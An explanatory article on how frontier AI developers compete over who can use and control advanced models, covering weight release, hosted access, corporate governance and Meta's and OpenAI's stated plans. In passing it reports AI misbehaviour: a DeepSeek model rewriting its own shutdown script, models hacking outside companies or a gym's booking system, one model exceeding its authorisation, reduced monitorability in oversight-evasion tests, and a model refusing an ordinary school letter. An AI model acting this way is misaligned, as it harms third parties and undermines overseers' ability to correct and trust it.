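# How frontier AI developers compete over who controls and who can use superintelligence

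## What are AI developers competing to control?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China. They compete for customers, chips and researchers. They also openly disagree about who should be able to use the strongest models, who should hold copies of them and who should make the decisions. This disagreement matters more because some of their leaders expect superintelligence within years.

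Strictly, superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, but companies use the word loosely. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman and two co-founders, uses it for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". OpenAI defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The three thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, at least sometimes uses the word for help with everyday tasks. His examples of "personal superintelligence" in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of August 2026, include an agent that plans baking recipes for him and his daughter and orders the ingredients. A promise to give everyone superintelligence is much bigger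 if it means AI that far exceeds the best humans than if it means an agent that helps with everyday tasks.

### The weights, and who gets near them

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, an enormous set of numbers, until its outputs are good. The weights then hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model or train it further.

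Training a model's weights is expensive and takes far more hardware than running the finished model. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) reports that Meta trained those models in a gigawatt-scale data centre. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released for download in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights). *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes it running on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. The weights that a developer guards or releases can therefore be stored and run on hardware that fits on a desk.

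Developers can choose among several arrangements between keeping a model to themselves and giving it away. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels, from a system that nobody outside the company can reach to one whose weights, code and training data are all public. Each step toward openness helps outside researchers but reduces the developer's control.

Internal deployment, the developer's own use of a model, is the most closed form of access. The company can see every use and can retrain the model or switch it off at any time. Outsiders may not know that the model exists, even if the company is using it to write code or help build the next model.

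Restricted access opens a model to users whom the developer or a government has approved. The weights stay on servers under the developer's control, so the developer can log requests, cut people off, and tighten the safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or limit certain requests. The developer can't always tell who is using the model, since approved users can share passwords and screens, but it can tell far more than if those users downloaded the weights. Meta let approved users download the weights of LLaMA, a language model that it offered to researchers case by case in February 2023 "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Within about a week somebody had leaked the weights, and anyone could download them (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, *Democratising AI*, 2023).

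When people talk about using AI, they usually mean hosted access. The customer types into an app such as ChatGPT, or connects other software to the model through a programming interface (API), and never receives the weights. The developer can watch for risky behaviour, cap requests, quickly replace the model and close accounts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits Toby Shevlane with the general idea of "structured access", in which a supplier provides a capability through an interface so that it can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. This control is incomplete, because users find prompts that get round the safeguards and competitors can train their own models on a stronger model's outputs (distillation).

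When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it loses most of these powers. It cannot see who runs the model, and it cannot fix or recall copies that people have already downloaded. It can still publish a better version or sue users who breach the licence, which for Muse Spark Open limits commercial use. Users can train the safeguards away, and the download does not include filters that ran on the developer's servers.

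DeepSeek has written this difference into its rules. A policy it published on 3 December 2026 requires separate approval before DeepSeek releases the weights of a model cleared for hosted service, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company also retests such models with the service's protections turned off, 赵 (2026) reported for the Beijing News in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*. The protections seem effective. About a week before the policy was published, the safety group Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them, ChinaTechNews reports.

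Developers often call all this "open source". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of model that the label usually covers: those whose weights anyone can download while the training data or other parts stay private, and the rarer ones where everything is public. Downloading a model does not make the recipient a rival laboratory. Solaiman noted in 2023 that personal hardware was unlikely to run large models. Two well-equipped desktops now can, though few households own them. Most people who use an open model will probably still rent it, but they can now choose the provider. Seven outside platforms offered Muse Spark Open on its first day.

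### Use, modification, profits, decisions

Companies that speak of "democratising" AI may be promising any of four things. Seger and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, wrote their paper because people kept confusing them. The paper separates the four as follows.

- **Use.** More people can operate the system. Low prices and simple interfaces do this, and so does a free tier.
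- **Development.** More people can modify a model or help to build one. Access to weights helps a great deal, but so do computing power, training and organised projects. BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, came out of a year's work by more than 1,000 volunteers, with French government funding.
- **Profits.** The money reaches people outside the companies, through taxes, philanthropy or a binding promise. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would oblige a firm to donate part of its profits once they passed a level such as 1% of the world's economic output.
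- **Governance.** More people influence the decisions about how AI is built, used and shared.

Public control of AI and broad access to it can conflict. If the public, properly consulted, wanted some systems kept from general use, following its wishes would reduce access. The paper's example is a drug-discovery tool that could also design chemical weapons. A few approved pharmaceutical researchers might use it, while everyone benefits from the medicines.

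Open release does not settle who decides, either. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, justified publishing its models by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger and colleagues point out that he did not say who should make a decision as large as publishing them. Stability AI made that decision alone, and nobody could reverse it afterwards.

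They conclude that governance comes first, because spreading the other three is good only when the people affected would want it. This principle is hard to dispute, but applying it is much more difficult. In their survey of methods, they find that national legislatures have no authority abroad and that volunteers in public consultations mainly represent themselves. They are more hopeful about assemblies chosen by lot, but a company has to agree to hand its decisions over to one.

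OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows that people can have one of the four without the others. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that subscribers on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans could use the model in two of OpenAI's products on the day it came out, 17 November 2026. Developers could use it through the API at $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output. Use is therefore open to many people who can pay, but OpenAI keeps the weights. It also receives the revenue, and any profit belongs to its owners, who include a nonprofit foundation. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company launched the model with stricter cybersecurity safeguards, which OpenAI says may interfere with some legitimate security testing. The safeguards may well be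 wise, but the affected testers had no vote in the decision.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) accepts that access alone is not enough and wants key decisions made "via democratic processes" and "not just made by AI labs". But he presents a choice between a handful of companies controlling superintelligence and people holding it in a decentralised way. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points to an option he leaves out, in which many providers compete. Under Altman's framing, OpenAI could remain the central supplier and still call the result decentralised.

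### The rivals and their owners

Four companies represent the main positions on release.

| Company | Leading model, late 2026 | Usual form of release | Who ultimately controls the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | Hosted access; open weights for some models, such as Muse Spark Open | Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, through shares with extra votes |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Hosted access | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors |
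| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | Hosted access for Fable, restricted access for Mythos | Seven co-founders, alongside a trust that elects most directors (structure proposed in October 2026) |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | Hosted access and open weights | Liang Wenfeng, its founder |

The last column has little to do with the one before it. Meta publishes some of its models' weights, yet Zuckerberg calls it "a founder-controlled company". He has given its board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, but his votes elect the board.

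Anthropic has a more elaborate arrangement, set out in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The filing, made on 26 October, provides for five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A single special share would give the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the terms as making the trust less of a check on the founders than it sounds, because founders and employees together can overrule it and it takes charge only when enough founders have left.

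### From OpenAI's founding to the withheld models

The dispute over who should have advanced AI began before the technology existed. Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014, and for a while it seemed to have most of the leading researchers. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to develop advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December, they and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, promising to publish its work and spread the benefits widely.

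Developers began to publish less, both because they needed money and because they feared misuse. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that it expected to need substantial resources, according to Euronews (2026). In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. The same year it held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse, and released the model in four sizes over nine months. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API. Other large companies also restricted access to their models. Solaiman found that by 2022 the more powerful language models tended to be closed, and the open ones came mostly from small organisations founded on openness. OpenAI still withholds the weights of its flagship models, although Altman now calls the original worry about GPT-2 "misplaced".

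Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, after disagreements over safety and OpenAI's direction. Anthropic also sold access to its models without releasing the weights.

Meta's models, by contrast, became widely available, partly by accident. After LLaMA leaked, Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 for anyone to download, with free commercial use for all but the largest companies. A year later it released a version with 405 billion parameters. Zuckerberg had a business reason as well as a principled one: he did not want Meta to depend on a rival's closed AI as it had depended on Apple's phones.

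On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. A week later the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day because investors were worried about demand for chips. R1 mattered to the argument over access because it showed that a company could keep its own weights secret and still see a close equivalent published online within months.

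In Meta's July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg said the rest of the decade would likely be the "decisive period" for whether superintelligence would empower individuals or replace "large swaths of society". In 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By August Zuckerberg was arguing that computer systems would end up safer if everyone had such abilities than if only a few companies did.

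## What does Meta mean by superintelligence for everyone?

Zuckerberg's claim about computer security applies his general theory about who should hold advanced AI. He set out the theory in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published on 10 August 2026. He thinks superintelligence is safest when many people and institutions hold it and check one another, which he calls a balance of power. In the interview on which Axios based *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were talking about.

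Mark Zuckerberg wants everyone to have an agent that knows their goals, including those for health, finances and hobbies, and works on them around the clock. Meta's products already reach billions of people, so the company could offer them such an agent fairly quickly.

### From conflicting values to universal access

The argument goes roughly like this.

1. People want different things, and some of these things conflict. "Humanity is not a monoculture," Zuckerberg writes.
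2. A single superintelligence would therefore have to put some people's values ahead of others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
3. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do in markets and democracies.
4. Everyone should therefore have a superintelligence working for them. Ideally, several companies with different values would build the underlying models, so that these could check one another too.

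If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, Zuckerberg argues, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when they were wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, he thinks courts would be fairer than they are today, because one side now often has more skill and money. He makes the same comparison for computer security and business. One person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, people would use them to find and repair weak points. One company with superintelligence would crush its competitors, but if every company had it, the economy would be more dynamic.

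PPC Land, a news site for the online advertising trade, points out that each example compares only two situations, one where a single person has the technology and one where everyone does. It is more likely that everyone will have an agent but some people will have much better ones. A tenant with a free superintelligent lawyer may still lose to a landlord who can pay for a thousand times as much computing power.

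Zuckerberg is surely right that no single system could please everyone, but no government does either, and people still have good reasons to prefer some governments to others. To show that rival agents would be better than one well-designed system, he has to show that their rivalry would turn out well, which depends a lot on the kind of harm. A court has a judge and rules, and a good lawyer can answer another good lawyer. But if somebody's agent helps them make a dangerous virus, their neighbour's agent can't do much about it.

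He does treat biological and chemical weapons separately. He asks for "additional humility" because there are few precedents, and he notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious problems with them. He would have governments control the physical materials and speed up the approval of new treatments. He would change the strategy if harmful examples began to emerge, but PPC Land notes that he gives no threshold or procedure for deciding this. Waiting for examples is reasonable when the first ones are likely to be small, but the first engineered pandemic might be large.

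### An agent on the user's side

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Zuckerberg complains that most labs use it to enforce one central set of values. His example is a leading model, which he doesn't name, that refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. He says Meta's agents should share their user's goals and values, not the company's, within "important legal and safety boundaries".

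Most people would probably side with him about the school letter. His standard works less well when one user's goals conflict with other people's interests. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes an Australian man who asked his agent to sign him up for gym classes. The agent served his goal by hacking the gym's reservation system and cancelling other people's bookings.

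Zuckerberg would presumably reply that his legal and safety boundaries rule this out. But Meta will draw those boundaries for its own agents, so its values will still shape what billions of agents refuse to do, even if they refuse less than its rivals' agents.

He also argues that the market will show whether Meta has succeeded. People won't hand their private affairs to agents they don't trust, and they won't trust agents that act against their interests. He concludes that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment to individuals' interests. This seems too quick, because people often adopt products before they know what the products do to them, and the people at the gym who lost their bookings had no say in whether somebody else adopted an agent. Wide use would be decent evidence that the agents are useful, but much weaker evidence about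 how they treat third parties or how they would behave if they became far more capable.

On 6 August, four days before the essay came out, Meta gave its critics an example when it disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports Meta's explanation that a "misconfiguration" during cybersecurity testing by Irregular, an outside firm Meta had hired, let the model reach the internet. The model then exploited a security flaw in another company's service. It was apparently Muse Spark 1.1, judging by the tags on the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Meta said it was investigating and promised a report.

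Meta doesn't seem to have been unusually careless. OpenAI and Anthropic had described similar incidents in the weeks before, and Irregular said Meta's incident came from the same test environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. We also can't learn much from the incident about giving the public access, since no member of the public was using the model. It raises more doubt about the idea that agents will stay on their users' side. Meta and Irregular were testing how well the model could attack computer systems, and neither wanted it to attack a real company.

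In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) quote Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Aguirre cited these incidents and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He called Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development.

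Zuckerberg had partly anticipated this. He calls human control over AI the "ultimate question" of the balance of power, and he again proposes having many agents with different owners so that no single system can dominate. He adds that people should direct most of the world's AI computing power, and that labs should watch self-improving systems closely and coordinate if they see signs of harm. He rejects slowing down, arguing that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models pull ahead.

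This is a reasonable answer to the fear that one AI system will take over. It does not really address Aguirre's doubt that people can control any such system. If he is right, a billion uncontrolled agents might well keep one another in check, but people would not be in charge.

### What Meta keeps and what it releases

Zuckerberg, without naming any company, says "the most dangerous scenario" would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He says that even a lab that believed it was acting responsibly would be moving toward a single superintelligence that no other system could check.

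His warning fits models a lab uses only internally much better than models it sells access to while keeping the weights private. This is convenient for Meta, which sells access to its best models and keeps their weights private.

In 2024 Zuckerberg made a stronger case for openness, writing that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", in part because it would stop a small number of companies from holding all the power (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Meta was then releasing its Llama models for download, including the largest. He said Meta could afford to do this because it didn't depend on selling access to models, so giving Llama away did not undercut its revenue as it would for a closed provider. But he also said on a podcast that year that it might not be safe to release the models openly if AI's capabilities changed significantly.

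In his July 2025 letter about personal superintelligence, Meta's chief executive made the exception more prominent. He still wanted to share the benefits as broadly as possible, but he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He also made an early version of his complaint about other labs, writing that some people in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on "a dole of its output".

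The first Muse models, which replaced Llama as Meta's main line, were closed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* presented an upgraded version in July 2026, when the company also launched an API that let other developers use its models. Because Meta could now sell access to its models, Zuckerberg's old business argument for giving them away was weaker.

With the August essay, he promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon". He said Meta could do so now that Meta Superintelligence Labs, its rebuilt AI division, was up and running. That suggests the reorganisation caused the gap in releases, although a year earlier he had talked about safety.

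Meta has kept this promise. On the day the essay came out, it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. It also said it would publish the weights of a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, Axios reported. It released them on 15 October, a little over nine weeks later, as Muse Spark Open, after giving the model extra safety training. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the two are the same model.

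Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September and would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). On 12 October it introduced its strongest models so far. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the company offers the standard version through the API and its coding tool, Muse Code, and the more powerful Muse Wonder Full to Muse Code subscribers. In the Muse app, subscribers were to get Muse Wonder first. Meta plans to use it to develop specialised models for everyone else.

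Muse Spark Open was already two releases behind Meta's best model when it became available to download. This appears to be deliberate. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said that for reasons of security and performance, Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Kitson contrasts this approach with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

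Wang and Zuckerberg don't strictly contradict each other, because paying customers can use Muse Wonder, so it is hardly secret. Still, Wang's position is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's reasons for open source. If open models prevent centralisation, the strongest models matter most, and those are the ones Meta keeps closed. Anthropic also held back Mythos for security reasons. Meta and Anthropic disagree about how many people should be able to use a frontier model, but neither currently gives anyone the weights of its best model.

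Muse Spark Open still gives real control to the people who run it. A hospital or a small company can use it without Meta's permission, and Meta can't later raise the price or read the queries. Meta said no other American company had released such a capable model for download. In practice, "personal superintelligence for everyone" therefore means at least three things: the best models for people who pay, specialised or weaker models for people who don't, and slightly older models for people who want their own copy.

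### Promises and their gaps

The essay also contains several more specific promises and a proposal for the whole industry. PPC Land describes the qualifiers "some" and "soon" in the essay's commitment to resume open releases as "load-bearing", and most of the other items are about as loosely worded.

| Subject | What Zuckerberg offers | What he leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Free use | Free versions that billions of people can use | How good they will be, and what will pay for them |
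| Extra computing power | An auction that gives everyone "the lowest price possible" | The bidding rules, and any limit on how much one customer can buy |
| Privacy | A mode in which not even Meta can see a user's information | When it will arrive, and whether it will be the default |
| Open releases | Some models, soon | Which models, how long after launch and under what licence |
| Release decisions | Independent directors who approve the safety criteria and review each release | Whether they can stop a release, and who oversees models that Meta uses only internally |
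| Government access | A proposal that leading labs share partly trained models | What officials may do with them, and whether Meta will start if its rivals refuse |

The auction matters most to the argument about power. Zuckerberg says it will direct computing capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable", but an auction measures value by what people will pay, and rich people can pay more. The free versions would guarantee everyone a minimum. Above that minimum, Meta would be selling the advantage that one side has over the other in the lawyer example.

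PPC Land's main complaint is about advertising. It counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", though Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter. Giving billions of people free agents will be expensive, and Meta already had capital expenditure of $31.08 billion and only $784 million of free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026. An agent that knows someone's health, finances and plans, and also shops for them, would be very useful to advertisers. Zuckerberg's definition of alignment in principle rules out an agent that steers its user towards Meta's advertisers, because it would be serving Meta's goals. He doesn't explain how Meta will resist the temptation to build one.

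Meta's largest AI business also fits poorly with Zuckerberg's view that superintelligence should be for invention more than automation. Advantage+ automatically chooses the audience, placement and budget for advertisements, which professional ad buyers used to do. It was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $75 billion a year, PPC Land reports.

The private mode could answer part of the objection. Axios reports that Meta AI's current policies let the company train its systems on nearly everything people type into the assistant, although Meta recently added an incognito mode. If Meta really couldn't see what people told their agents, it would struggle to use this information for advertising, but it would also struggle to notice when somebody was planning a crime. In the same essay, Zuckerberg says that labs should help law enforcement identify people who try to misuse their systems,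 but he doesn't explain how Meta would do this for conversations it can't read.

Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, is a critic of Meta who agrees with part of its plan. He told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg is right about the importance of open-source AI, which people need to protect things like voting systems from AI-assisted hacking. But he said that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open, and he wants as much competition as possible. Zuckerberg also says he wants several frontier labs with different values, but he wants Meta to lead them because he thinks most of the others serve companies and governments and would tilt the balance towards institutions.

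#### Who can overrule Zuckerberg?

Zuckerberg writes that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. This is why he gave the directors their new role. But he controls the votes that elect them, so a director who blocked an important release could lose their seat at the next election.

He replies that the heads of all frontier labs have extensive authority over releases, and he invites the others to set up something similar. He would also like a version for the whole industry. His point about his rivals is fair, and a board with a formal duty to consider safety is better than one without it. But this doesn't answer the objection. OpenAI's directors, for instance, are appointed by a foundation, not through Altman's shares.

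Meta had written release rules before the essay. In April 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* introduced one set, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in which the company commits to reviewing the rules at least once a year. When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, it said the model met the release thresholds in a framework with a different name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta did not say in the announcement whether its directors had approved those thresholds or reviewed the release.

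In their new role, the directors approve the criteria for releasing models, but the scenario Zuckerberg considers most dangerous is one where a lab never releases its model. As he describes the arrangement, Meta could train a very powerful system and use it only internally without triggering the review.

#### Early copies for the government

Zuckerberg proposes that frontier labs share unfinished versions of new models with the US government, along with technical staff. These versions, called checkpoints, are copies of a model's weights saved partway through training. Officials could then look for security holes that a model could exploit and repair critical systems before the public got access to it. PPC Land describes this as a trade in which the government sees models early and in return doesn't delay their release.

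There is a good case for this approach, because some of the most important systems, such as power grids and hospital networks, take a long time to repair, and a few weeks of warning could prevent real damage. The approach might also avoid the choice between releasing a dangerous model at once and keeping it from nearly everyone.

But the proposal is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory. Zuckerberg wants "a balance of power that favors individuals" and lists government tyranny and surveillance among the dangers of AI. Yet he also wants the defenders who keep bad actors in check, including the police and the military, to have "a greater balance of power and resources" than everyone else. He concedes that the government might have "some period of advantage in using advanced systems". A model that can find vulnerabilities in a power grid's software can also find them in a journalist's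 phone, and he suggests no rule that would limit officials to the first use.

He answers that the state in a free society has always had more weapons and better intelligence than its citizens, and that sharing checkpoints would strengthen the state without restricting or delaying what individuals can use. Sharing may not restrict or delay public access to any single model, but labs train new models all the time, so by the time the public received one, the government could already be using an early copy of the next.

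## How does OpenAI plan to distribute its most capable systems?

Like Zuckerberg, Sam Altman fears a future in which a few companies control superintelligence, and he wants everyone to have a powerful AI of their own. But he would provide it almost entirely as a service from OpenAI. The company would therefore keep a lot of power over its users, so it matters who controls it.

### A personal AGI for everyone on Earth

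*Our principles* (Altman, April 2026) lists five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The first three are mostly reasons to give people as much AI as possible, and the last two are mostly about what to do when that becomes dangerous. In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, turned the principles into a plan in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They want to build an automated AI researcher, speed up the economy and "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

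They compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. Electric light was useful straight away, but the larger gains came later, as more people got power and found new uses for it. OpenAI had similarly written in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that it expected access to advanced AI to become a "foundational utility" like electricity, clean water or food.

Most households are happy to buy electricity without owning a power station, but governments usually regulate electricity companies' prices and make them serve everyone in their area. Altman and Pachocki say public oversight matters but don't propose either of these rules for AI. Without them, OpenAI's customers would have much less protection than the comparison with electricity suggests.

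The automated researcher is harder to reconcile with the rest of the plan. Altman and Pachocki think that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. They say they need this help because alignment is a hard research problem. They may well be right, but an automated researcher would also be extremely useful to anyone who wanted to compete with OpenAI, and they don't say who else would get one.

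### Adapting one release at a time

OpenAI calls its method iterative deployment. It releases a system somewhat more capable than the last one, people discover what it is good for and what goes wrong, and everyone adjusts before the next release. The alternative is to work in private for years and then release something far more powerful without warning. Altman traces iterative deployment to the staged release of GPT-2.

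ChatGPT is the best-known example, and OpenAI badly underestimated how popular it would be. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says the company had to pay about 200 people to test ChatGPT before its launch in November 2022. OpenAI had already trained the stronger GPT-4, and he saw ChatGPT mainly as a way to prepare the servers for it. Then so many people signed up that the login system broke. This supports Altman's view that a company can't predict how people will react to a model until they have it. It also means OpenAI can't reliably keep each step small.

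The method works best when early harms are small enough to recover from and people have time to respond. Altman writes that society and technology need time to develop together. Yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, which gives a hospital little time to repair its software. The public also can't adapt to models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Altman allows for periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". He says the company will be cautious when uncertain and relax its limits as evidence comes in. He promises to be open about when and why the principles change, but doesn't say what evidence would be enough to relax the limits or who would judge it.

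By August, Altman was criticising other people for wanting to make a similar trade. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) describes an interview in which he said that some people were so nervous about AI that they wanted to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley thinks he almost certainly meant Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. OpenAI made a similar trade less than two weeks later.

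### Who got GPT-6 Astra?

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity. The rating meant the model could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had slowed the release to do more safety testing. Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) dates the pause to about a month before the launch.

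On 3 September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak Access, a programme for approved customers. Fortune (2026) reports that they could use it for common cyber-defence tasks, but only certain partners got its most advanced cyber abilities. A day later OpenAI began releasing it to Business customers and Pro subscribers, who pay $100 or $200 a month, according to Hall (2026) in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised the model to all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, and to developers, within days.

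In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme that vets users for cybersecurity work with strict identity checks. Parameter (2026) reports that in April OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer requests for legitimate defensive work, to users in the scheme's highest tiers. Anthropic had restricted Mythos a week earlier.

The two companies' approaches are closer than Altman's remark about liberty suggests. Anthropic keeps Mythos from the general public, while OpenAI sells Astra widely but tries to keep the model's most dangerous abilities from most customers. OpenAI's approach gives far more people a very good model, but it depends on the safeguards working, because anyone who bypassed them would have abilities that OpenAI meant for a few partners.

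Some evidence suggested that Astra was safer than its predecessor in other ways. OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond what they were authorised to do when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and Axios reports that the company called this decline serious.

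#### How much would a personal AGI cost?

Brockman told Stratechery that ChatGPT has a billion users and that perhaps a third of the United States population uses it weekly. Most users are probably on the free version, which OpenAI did not list among the plans that included GPT-6 Astra in September or GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Giving everyone the best model today would be expensive. A personal agent working around the clock could plausibly read a million tokens a day and write 100,000. At the API price of GPT-6.2 Astra, that would cost $12 a day, or about $360 a month, which is far more than most people in the world could pay.

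OpenAI can fairly reply that prices are falling fast. In 2025 it estimated that the cost of a given level of AI had been falling about 40-fold a year. If this continued, the same agent would cost about $9 a month after a year. But by then richer customers would be using a better OpenAI model. Falling prices could eventually give everyone an AI as good as today's best, while their landlords and governments would still have better ones.

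### Many users, but how many providers?

OpenAI keeps its flagship models closed but releases the weights of some others. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The smaller one can run on a good laptop. Meta also keeps its flagship models closed, but its latest open weights were only two releases behind its best model. OpenAI has never promised to open its flagship models after a delay.

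The Decoder complained that Altman left out competing providers, which was a fair reading of the April text, but OpenAI has since said more. In June, Altman and Pachocki said they wanted "many people, companies, communities, and countries" to be able to "build, benefit, and hold power". On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". The piece also proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

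OpenAI now says it wants competitors, but it does much less to help them exist. A business that builds a useful product on OpenAI's API can earn a lot of money, but it still depends on OpenAI for the model. API access creates more customers and perhaps more software companies, but no new providers of frontier models. A new provider would need model weights or an enormous amount of computing power. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips, and few organisations could buy that many.

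In late October, Altman argued on a podcast against having a single superintelligence, a position that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls OpenAI's "Trillion AIs" future. But if a trillion AIs all ran on OpenAI's models, they would probably share many of the same flaws, and OpenAI could change them all. Brockman's description of the product strategy suggests that OpenAI is moving toward such a shared system, as he wants "one AGI, one system, one unified stack" that people use both at home and at work.

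OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if another project shares its values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. This is an unusual promise for a company. Keeping it would leave one fewer competitor, but the founders made it because they were worried about a race as well as a monopoly. The promise is still on OpenAI's website, though the company has said little publicly about how it now interprets it.

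### Who controls OpenAI?

In 2017, the founders argued about control while discussing whether to create a for-profit company, which Elon Musk wanted to run. In September, Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He wrote that the goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind would create one, and Sutskever replied that it would be a bad idea to set up a company that let Musk become a dictator. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk left in 2018 after failing to win over the other leaders, according to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

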